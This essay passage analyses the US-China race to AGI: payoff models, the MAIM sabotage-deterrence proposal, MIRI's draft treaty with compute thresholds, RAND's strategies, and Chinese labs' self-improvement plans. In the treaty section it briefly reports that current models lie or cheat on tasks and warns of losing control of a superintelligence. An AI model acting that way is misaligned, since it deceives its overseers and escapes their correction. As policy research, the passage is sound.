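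Economic superiority would take longer. Suppose AGI lets the leader's economy grow by 30% a year while its rival's grows by 5%, and the two start out equal. After one year the leader's economy is 24% larger, and after two years it is 53% larger. If the rival then gets AGI and grows just as fast, the ratio stops rising. A 53% lead is valuable, but it wouldn't let one country dictate terms to the other. After ten years the leader's economy would be more than eight times as large, but only if the rival were kept from getting AGI for the whole decade. Even Anthropic hopes for a lead of only two years.

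The last step is getting the other side to accept terms. Aschenbrenner's offer assumes that Beijing would believe both that it had lost and that America would keep its promise not to interfere. The promise may be harder to believe than the loss, because an America with complete military dominance could break it later and China could do nothing about it. An offer made earlier, while China still had some power to resist, would be easier to believe. But America would then have less leverage, and if Beijing expected to lose, it might prefer sabotage to a deal.

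### What the winner does next

A short lead might give America military superiority without stopping China from catching up, and so fall short of a decisive advantage. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asks people who favour racing what America would do if it got AGI a year before China. In the essay's scenario, Xi declares a national emergency and China starts racing to build its own, now knowing that AGI can be built and much of how to build it.

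Gwern lists some things America could do if it reached AGI first. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and enforce the ban with air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could also try to placate China by sharing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth before the Chinese AGIs arrived. Gwern wants anyone who favours racing to say which of these they have in mind, and why a real government would carry it out instead of easier half-measures. Asking the AGI for a better idea would not help if the government has already refused to consider the only workable plans.

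Gwern argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question when they learned that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programmes. As soon as America got the bomb, other countries had a reason to want one. The mathematician John von Neumann's answer was to attack Moscow immediately. Gwern thinks this could at least in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

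The objection is weaker if AI improves itself so quickly that a year is enough to gain military dominance. It is also weaker if the lead keeps widening, as Anthropic expects. But a widening lead only delays the rival from reaching any particular level of capability, and for some capabilities, whether the rival reaches that level matters more than how far behind it is.

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, argues that being ahead doesn't remove the danger from a rival's AI. If China built an AI that could disrupt America's nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time, America would be in serious danger, even if an American system could disrupt China's more reliably. China would have the same reason to fear the American system.

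Adler concludes that a winner would have to contain its rival by preventing it from ever reaching certain capabilities. It would also have to verify that the rival had stopped trying, since otherwise the rival might overtake it later or lose control of an AI in the rush to catch up. He thinks persuading China to give up might take a dominant lead, which the United States can't count on having. He also warns that researchers have done very little work on how to confirm that a country isn't building AGI.

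If he is right, America would still have to find out what was happening in Chinese data centres after winning, which is the same problem that makes a treaty difficult. It would perhaps have more power to insist on access. As Adler points out, the same monitoring methods could help the two countries slow or avoid the race, which is a reason to develop them now whichever side one expects to win.

### Where the plans end

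None of these plans reaches a stable end without agreement or coercion. Aschenbrenner's plan needs both, and so does the one in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei thinks a nation only three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another. Ideally, every country would eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed committed to such repression. China could therefore either accept the coalition's terms or live under a chip embargo.

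Anthropic's paper describes no end to the race, consistent with its view that there is no finish line. America would stay ahead, deter aggression with its "overwhelming AI advantage", and use its leverage to get Beijing's cooperation. Trump's aim of keeping the lead is similar, but he shows less interest in cooperation. Neither approach needs a treaty, but Anthropic's would mean keeping advanced chips from China indefinitely, and both leave the problem in Adler's example unsolved.

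The leading country could come closest to an end state without agreement or coercion by using its lead for defence, so that a rival's AGI could do little harm. This works best against hacking. Representative Brian Mast has argued that even six days with a better model matter because America could use them to find and close security holes, according to an article posted by the office of Senator Banks (2026). Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Even a short lead can therefore improve security in ways that last after the other side catches up.

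Defence against other threats is less promising. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because the attacker has a strong advantage. A country with an early lead could still use it to develop vaccines and better ways to detect new diseases. But a government that couldn't defend itself well enough would need to know whether its rival was developing biological weapons, and have a way to stop the rival if it was.

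## The view that the race can only be managed

In Adler's account, the winner would still have to watch and contain its rival. A third camp doubts that there would be a winner. Its members mostly agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and some think this is why a race would end badly for every country in it. Others expect the country that falls behind to attack rather than lose. Still others think nobody could control what they had built. People often treat these arguments as one, but they may imply different government policies.

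### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who holds two assumptions should be afraid to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are well informed and rational, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman take both assumptions from the people they disagree with, and don't defend either.

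They begin with war. If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing would have to treat the project as a threat to its existence. It might then attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, with hackers or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this risk:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing, and America has no reason to race either.
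- America might hide how close it is. They think the project would be too large for that, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* gives an idea of the scale. Investors in a single American programme, Stargate, promised $100 billion to $500 billion, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money.
- China might think it could still win. That means a very close race, in which America has no spare months to spend on safety.

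Better security at the labs, which Aschenbrenner thinks essential, doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps up and the American lead disappears, but if security stops them, China has more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they point out that the danger is greater if the case for racing is right. A system that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. And it would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, which would also leave its builders the least time to learn how to control it.

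Even if the builders kept control of an American AGI, whoever commanded it would be as far ahead of the rest of America as America was of China. The commander might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment. Such a lead would make a coup much easier, so a race meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is much weaker against someone who wants only a general technological lead, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. The argument about war is also weaker if superintelligence arrives suddenly enough to give a decisive advantage, because China might not see it coming in time to attack. Large data centres are easy to see, but companies also build them for ordinary business, so they show only that a country could be building superintelligence. A race could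 still lead to war less directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They illustrate it with a payoff of 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. To fit their description, a country that races alone should get 2 and its trusting rival 0. (Their table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) With the corrected numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even very poor verification could be good enough.

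But this result depends on a lone victory being worth little. Katzke and Futerman value it at a fifth of joint restraint. In the earlier worked example, a lone racer's payoff falls that low only if the chance of disaster is 88%. They write that their analysis holds even if governments only mildly prefer restraint. The game would still be of the same kind, but restraint would require more trust. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a government would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before doing so itself.

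Another of their examples shows more clearly what verification could do. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A government that cares only about survival will build it, even though it might kill everyone. The same government should hold back if inspections convince it that the chance of a Chinese project is below 10%.

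Other modellers have also found that selfish states could cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

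### The threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman count an attack on an AI project among the dangers of racing, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of such an attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

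They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country's survival because the rival could either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They conclude that no great power will let a rival build it without responding. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three men asked American readers to imagine Beijing in the lead and close to recursive self-improvement. Most Americans would probably expect their government to respond, and Chinese readers could reasonably expect the same of theirs.

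*Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*, a critical post on an online forum, quotes the list of measures that a threatened state might take. They become steadily more violent:

1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage, with the help of blackmail or hackers, to degrade training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks, and attacks on power plants near the data centres.
4. Physical ("kinetic") attacks.
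5. Threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Because each side knows the other can do this, neither should dare to grab for dominance. MAIM's great attraction is that it needs no treaty and no trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors call it the default regime, meaning that states would behave this way without adopting it as a policy. They don't recommend that America stop competing, and they want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They dismiss a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The forum post calls this odd, since the regime they prefer sounds like a hot war.

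The best-developed criticism comes from RAND. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised objections to the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr's later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates them and offers an alternative. Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know when to try, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra support this second doubt. Americans can't agree on whether a model they can all use is AGI, so Chinese intelligence officers will have a hard time judging one that is still inside a lab.

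Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies mainly to physical attacks. Hackers could spoil a training run at far less cost and risk, and might not get caught. But this would only delay the victim, which could restart from a saved copy of the model and would still have its researchers' knowledge. Even bombing a data centre would destroy chips and buildings more than knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore regards deterrence as a way to slow AI progress, not to stop it for good. A worse problem, according to the paper, is that as projects get better at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, a missile strike becomes the only credible threat left, which makes the balance dangerously unstable.

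A delay could still be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate. But the threat of sabotage also gives the leading country a reason to hurry, because it might be able to block an attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would search the other's programme for signs of a final push for superintelligence, without having agreed on what those signs were.

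Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could survive a first strike and hit back, so striking first gained nothing, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. He would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their infrastructure and societies much harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have a similar aim. They want the United States to get through the race without disaster, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win it or slow it.

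Mazarr's alternative depends on his forecast that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly. He expects thousands of small steps, with years between many discoveries and their practical use, so no single moment would be worth a war. He reports that Chinese experts seem to see the competition this way now, which is some evidence against the idea that MAIM is already the default. But if he is wrong about the pace, promises and resilience might do little to help the country that fell behind.

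### A halt, because nobody could control the result

MAIM tries to stop one country from getting superintelligence alone. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thinks it doesn't much matter who gets it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that anyone who built it with current methods would lose control of it, with human extinction a plausible result. Nobody can fully interpret a model's parameters or directly write goals into them, and developers still can't reliably stop their models from lying or cheating on tasks. While these easier problems remain unsolved, they see little reason to trust the same methods on a system smarter than its makers.

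Their answer is a halt that could last for decades, led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The draft limits training by the total number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

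Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small company could therefore do useful work with its own chips but could not secretly train a large model on them in any reasonable time.

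The most controversial part of Scher and colleagues' proposal is a ban on some research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer wouldn't have to tell anyone. A single advance can do more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. So a limit on compute can't last unless governments also limit research that reduces the compute needed. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the ban narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

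If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft therefore still allows something like MAIM, but with a written rule that defines when a country has gone too far.

Whether all this is worth it depends partly on how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure or none. Amodei puts the chance that things will go catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%. In the earlier worked example, risks of that size leave both governments in a prisoner's dilemma, because the game becomes a stag hunt only when the risk reaches 40%.

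Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk is more than enough to justify action, and point out that governments act against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. The worked example fits this view only if disaster is given a much lower value. It used 0, not far below the 20 for a rival's victory. If a government uses −300 instead, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk reaches 10%. People who agree about the probability can therefore still disagree about the race, because some regard extinction as far worse than defeat and others regard the two as about equally bad.

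The problem may also be easier than MIRI believes. Anthropic hopes to have AI do much of the research on alignment, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that systems that are good enough may not be safe to rely on. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Clark (2026) discusses in *Import AI 473*, gives another reason for doubt. He argues that self-improvement can't accelerate without limit, because each new generation of models will always take some time to train. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ord adds that research at ten times human speed would still bring a decade of progress every year.

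Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty because countries could cheat, so a halt might reward the least honest one. Scher and colleagues expect China and America each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they want governments to find existing chips rather than rely on voluntary declarations. But even perfect inspectors couldn't stop a country from openly expelling them and starting to train.

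The draft is weakest here because it keeps the chips so that people can still use today's AI. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The milder version is a compromise, and it relies on the other members to react quickly.

It isn't obvious which country this would favour. The draft lists the loss of the American technological lead among its costs. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If the chips stayed where they were and the agreement collapsed openly, America could train much faster than China. China would therefore have more to fear from an open collapse, while America might worry more about a hidden project, since secret work is the better way for the weaker side to catch up. A treaty that addressed one country's main worry could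 easily leave the other dissatisfied.

### Managing without a halt

The AI Futures Project, whose model put the effect of Anthropic's delay at a few days, published its own plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while both countries keep making progress. It presents this future, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

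Plan A would make all AI research public, so that governments could see every developer's work and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. This deals with the domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman worry about, because no small group would have the only superintelligence. The two countries would also deliberately set up "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power. These threats would back a deal that both countries had already accepted, whereas under MAIM they arise between rivals who are still racing.

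Openness helps cheats as well as inspectors. A secret project could read all the published research and would need fewer chips every year to use it. Scher and colleagues want to restrict the same research for this reason. Openness might still be the better choice if secret projects are easy to find, since it removes much of the advantage of secret discoveries, but it would be a poor choice if a project could hide for a few years and then overtake developers who were deliberately going slowly.

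RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy would keep America's options open rather than commit it to any one of these plans. According to the summary by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, RAND's researchers think America should act now to preserve those options because so much is unknown about the path to superintelligence. The strategy calls for investing in AI safety, monitoring frontier AI at home and abroad, and developing the technology to verify an agreement before anyone signs one. It also calls for rebuilding the security agencies for AI and preparing citizens and companies for emergencies.

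The researchers compare seven strategies, which range from American dominance to a verified global moratorium. The bleakest, for use if everything else fails, is a network of self-sufficient settlements in which some people might survive. The choice between them depends on five questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for going faster is stronger |
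| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Build and use it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Agreements become possible | Only coercion can restrain them |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
| Can controls suppress a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | A rival can press ahead regardless |

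The other plans rest on different factual judgments. Scher and colleagues think the danger may be close and that restraint is possible once leaders understand the danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors are skeptical of a moratorium but think rivals can suppress each other's projects. Mazarr doubts that suppression would work or that one country could gain a decisive advantage.

A government that followed RAND's advice to keep every option open could find after several years that it had lost the option of a moratorium without ever deciding against it. Each year of normal competition puts more chips in more places and improves the algorithms, which makes a halt harder to verify. Clark thinks America isn't doing even as much as RAND advises. He compares its present strategy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

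### Where the arguments pull apart

The greatest practical conflict is over whether AI infrastructure should be easy to find. An inspected halt and MAIM both require each country to know where the other's chips are, and MAIM also requires that the chips remain vulnerable. Mazarr wants America to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. That might well make a war less likely, but it would also make a limit on training much harder to verify.

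Researchers also disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement would need little of it, because no rational government with even limited trust in the others would want to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues plan for violations, which seems safer because a government that thinks the risk of disaster is small could rationally cheat.

The arguments also give Beijing different reasons to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that whoever controls superintelligence could dominate everyone else, but a Chinese leader who believed only that warning might race harder. Scher and colleagues warn that nobody would control it. A leader who was certain of this would have no reason to race even if America did, because winning would be as deadly as losing. American officials can't easily make that case while American companies and politicians promise Americans lasting military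 superiority.

Threatening sabotage first and negotiating a halt later would combine the plans, but the threats might lead each country to move its chips to secret locations. Any later treaty would then have to begin by finding them.

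## The view that there is no single race to AGI

Most of these plans assume that China is trying to build AGI, or soon will be. A fourth camp thinks that American companies are racing each other to AGI, while Beijing mainly wants to use AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices. In this camp's view, the idea of a race between the two countries is largely an American one.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, made this case in The Wire China after the White House published its AI action plan in July 2025. They wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought today's methods were a promising step towards it but probably wouldn't be enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear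 whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

They did see a race among American companies, which justified it by citing the threat of a Chinese AGI. The companies warned of losing to China when they asked for more energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. But the threat could be real even if companies profit from it, so the argument depends on what China is doing.

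Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States and China are competing in several AI races. In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to improve many industries, and that AGI is not their goal. Chinese companies compete to get more out of each chip, to spread their models by giving away the weights, and to put AI into cars, robots and other machines. Developers now download more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

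Contrasting efficiency with AGI is odd, though. A lab that needs half as many chips to run a model can run twice as many copies of it, and those copies can do AI research as well as answer customers' questions.

Comparing American companies with the Chinese government is also misleading. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI than the Biden administration and more interested in keeping American technology dominant around the world. The two countries look more alike if one compares their governments with each other and their companies with each other.

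### What Beijing has asked for

The best evidence of the party-state's aims is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council (2025) sent to every province and ministry in August 2025. The plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. None of these targets concerns AGI. Much of the plan covers ordinary uses such as crop breeding, elder care, housekeeping and public tenders.

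The plan also aims to strengthen political control. The State Council wants AI to help give early warning of threats to public security, enforce regulations, and carry out "cyberspace governance", which includes identifying information precisely and dealing with risks in real time. It also wants AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". Because the Chinese Communist Party values control so highly, it has its own reason to be wary of an AI that nobody could control.

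But the same document calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and for investors willing to wait years for a return. It also supports research on several technical paths and on new model designs. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's report that Chinese advisers doubt today's methods, but a government looking for a better path to AGI would ask for much the same things.

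Beijing focuses on adoption and the party has not made AGI a public target, but it clearly cares who is ahead. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI+ as a continuation of the 2017 plan and its aim of global leadership by 2030. An essay in American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for that leadership "beyond dispute", but argues that China measures success differently from America.

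### Whether the first AGI would settle much

Another argument against a single race rests on the nature of the technology rather than on what Beijing wants. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed the world, but the essay calls them "normal" because people used them as tools. Jan Krikke adds in *Asia Times* that electricity never had a single owner and that its benefits went to those who applied it well.

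In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change, and they don't treat the delay as a reason to relax.

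This makes a short lead in AGI worth less. Suppose testing a drug takes eight years in both countries, and America gets AGI eight months before China. If China cuts its testing time to seven years, Chinese patients get the drug first. A country could therefore gain more by reforming its institutions than by training the best model. China's AI+ targets aren't a good measure of such reform, because an office can give every employee an AI agent and keep working as before.

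The argument is weaker for hacking and AI research, neither of which requires institutions to change first. The case for racing depends heavily on these uses. To test for recursive self-improvement, Kapoor and his colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They conclude that agents can't yet do such research, although agents are improving fast on tasks whose results are easy to check. If agents become able to do open-ended research, a head start could still matter a great deal inside the labs, even while hospitals and courts changed slowly.

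### What the Chinese labs say

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), Chan wrote that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. He named two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. These are important exceptions because the two men run two of China's best-known labs. At a Tokyo meeting described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese academic similarly said that hundreds of smaller Chinese companies want practical products, while the big ones are also pursuing AGI. The big companies are the ones that matter in a race to AGI, because few companies can train a frontier model.

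The list of exceptions has grown since then, and the clearest case is Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, a Beijing startup that makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In July its founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a "Touch High" plan, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would develop "fully self-training" models. It defined the term to mean that each new GLM model would train in environments that the previous one had built, as quoted in 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*.

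- **Data:** models compete with and grade one another to produce training material.
- **Environments:** agents turn real work into practice tasks, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
- **Infrastructure:** models rewrite the software that trains and runs them.

Even on paper this is not quite "fully" self-training, because people would still spot-check the data.

A few days later Tang said the smallest version of the loop already existed. 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, reported that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of moving a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese chips. In two weeks the amount of work the system could handle roughly tripled. The agent also traced a delay in moving cached data and cut the time lost from more than 30% to under 1%. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) adds that the service runs on more than 100,000 Chinese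 chips. It also quotes Tang as saying that Zhipu is still far from recursive self-improvement, and that people set the goals and review every risky change.

This is real engineering progress, but running a model three times faster doesn't make it any smarter. It does free chips for other work, including training the next model, and Zhipu particularly needs them. On a results call in August, Tang said that with limited data and compute, it was doubtful whether simply building bigger models was worthwhile. *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (可, 2026) reports that Tang's colleague Liu Debing described five stages of AI: chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and an autonomous AI that improves itself. Zhipu placed itself between the second and fourth stages.

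Tang had investors to impress, and talk of self-improvement helps to sell shares. But a stock exchange notice is still better evidence than a blog post, because a listed company has to account to its shareholders for the money it raises. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that in November he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, but also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

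Tencent is more cautious. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in June that he wanted to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI, with teams for basic models, products and new kinds of research. 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) also reports his suggestion that smaller models which match bigger ones may be more valuable in today's China. He called the race a "long-term game", according to the headline of Deng's *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (2026). So a company can aim for AGI without expecting it soon or hurrying to be first.

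Interest in self-improvement goes beyond these two companies. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which sets out a five-stage path to it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts had long insisted China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. By November, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that Chinese AI companies were becoming AGI-pilled but not "ASI-pilled", meaning that they took AGI seriously but not artificial superintelligence. If this one blogger's impression is right, Chinese labs may want AGI without believing that whoever gets it first will rule the world.

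### Where the money goes

At first sight, the spending figures support the sceptics. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Zhipu set aside HK$23.5 billion (roughly $3 billion), about 60% of its new funds, for its next model, self-training and computing. It expects this money to last until the middle of 2028, but the four American companies planned to spend more than that every two days.

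A company may have a small budget because its aims are modest or because it can't get more chips or capital. Chan thinks lack of access to both partly explains why Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency. How Zhipu divides its spending is perhaps better evidence of its aims than how much it spends, because a company with limited money that puts most of it into its next model and a self-improvement loop is serious about them.

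China's state funding reflects yet another set of priorities. China has a new $138 billion venture capital fund, and Chan says robotics and other "embodied AI" are a key target for it. He reserves the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" for the effort to make chips without foreign suppliers. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Domestic companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market before 2023.

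Chips are useful for adoption, weapons and AGI, so this spending can't show which of them Beijing wants most. Its import policy is better evidence. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, accepting slower progress now in return for independence later. A government that thought AGI was a year away and would decide everything would presumably let its labs buy every good chip they could get, so the limits suggest that in early 2026 Beijing was planning for a long contest.

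The companies' goals, the party's plans and the budgets therefore differ somewhat. Several leading labs say they want AGI, and Zhipu is putting most of its new money into it. The party's plans focus on adoption and control, and the state's largest effort is in chips. Chan's and Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusions about the government still look sound, but both wrote before most of the statements from Zhipu and Tencent.

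### If belief in the race helps to create it

Thompson often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. This argument fails if Beijing isn't racing to AGI. The race would then depend partly on Americans believing in it, as some earlier arms races did, and better information about China might end it.

That would work only if fear of China was the reason for racing. In the earlier worked example, a government that knew its rival was holding back still gained by racing as long as the chance of disaster was below 40%. Trump has already treated America's lead as a reason not to cooperate. The American labs also compete with each other. Good news about China wouldn't change that, but it would weaken their best argument against rules that slowed them all equally.

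The information would also go out of date. A cluster built to serve factories can be used to train a frontier model if the owner's plans change, so Washington would have to keep checking. Washington could also learn something from the terms Beijing was willing to accept. A government with no plans for AGI would give up little by promising not to train one, but it might want many chips for other purposes and lose a lot under a cap, so a Chinese refusal to accept a cap wouldn't prove that China was secretly racing.

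Even if the sceptics were right in 2024, they may no longer be right about the labs. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote a widely read post about helping to build AI that would soon match his own skills. He explained that if he stopped or sabotaged the work, other companies would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI openly and cheaply.

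A mistaken belief can start a race that continues after the belief is corrected. Liu is one engineer, and part of his worry is about his job, but he reasons just as the American labs do. Learning that Washington once exaggerated the Chinese threat won't reassure him. He would need evidence that the American companies were slowing down. Chan argues that American export controls pushed Beijing to seek self-sufficiency in chips, and Beijing is unlikely to abandon that effort because Americans have changed their minds about a race.

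There may still be time to keep a race between labs from becoming one between states. Beijing has power over its labs through security assessments and control of chip imports, and it has not publicly told them to reach AGI first. A national target for AGI would be a sign that this was changing, as would an order to concentrate the country's best chips in one or two labs. A sudden decision to let labs buy all the Nvidia chips they could get would be stronger evidence than another announcement from Zhipu.

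## Can the American lead be kept?

Whatever Beijing intends, Chinese labs are close behind American ones, and the case for winning the race depends on the United States at least keeping its lead. In late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed by a few months on public tests, but the United States had at least seven times as much computing power. Outsiders could only guess how far ahead the unreleased American models were.

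### Months behind

On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far it trailed closed models, using an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

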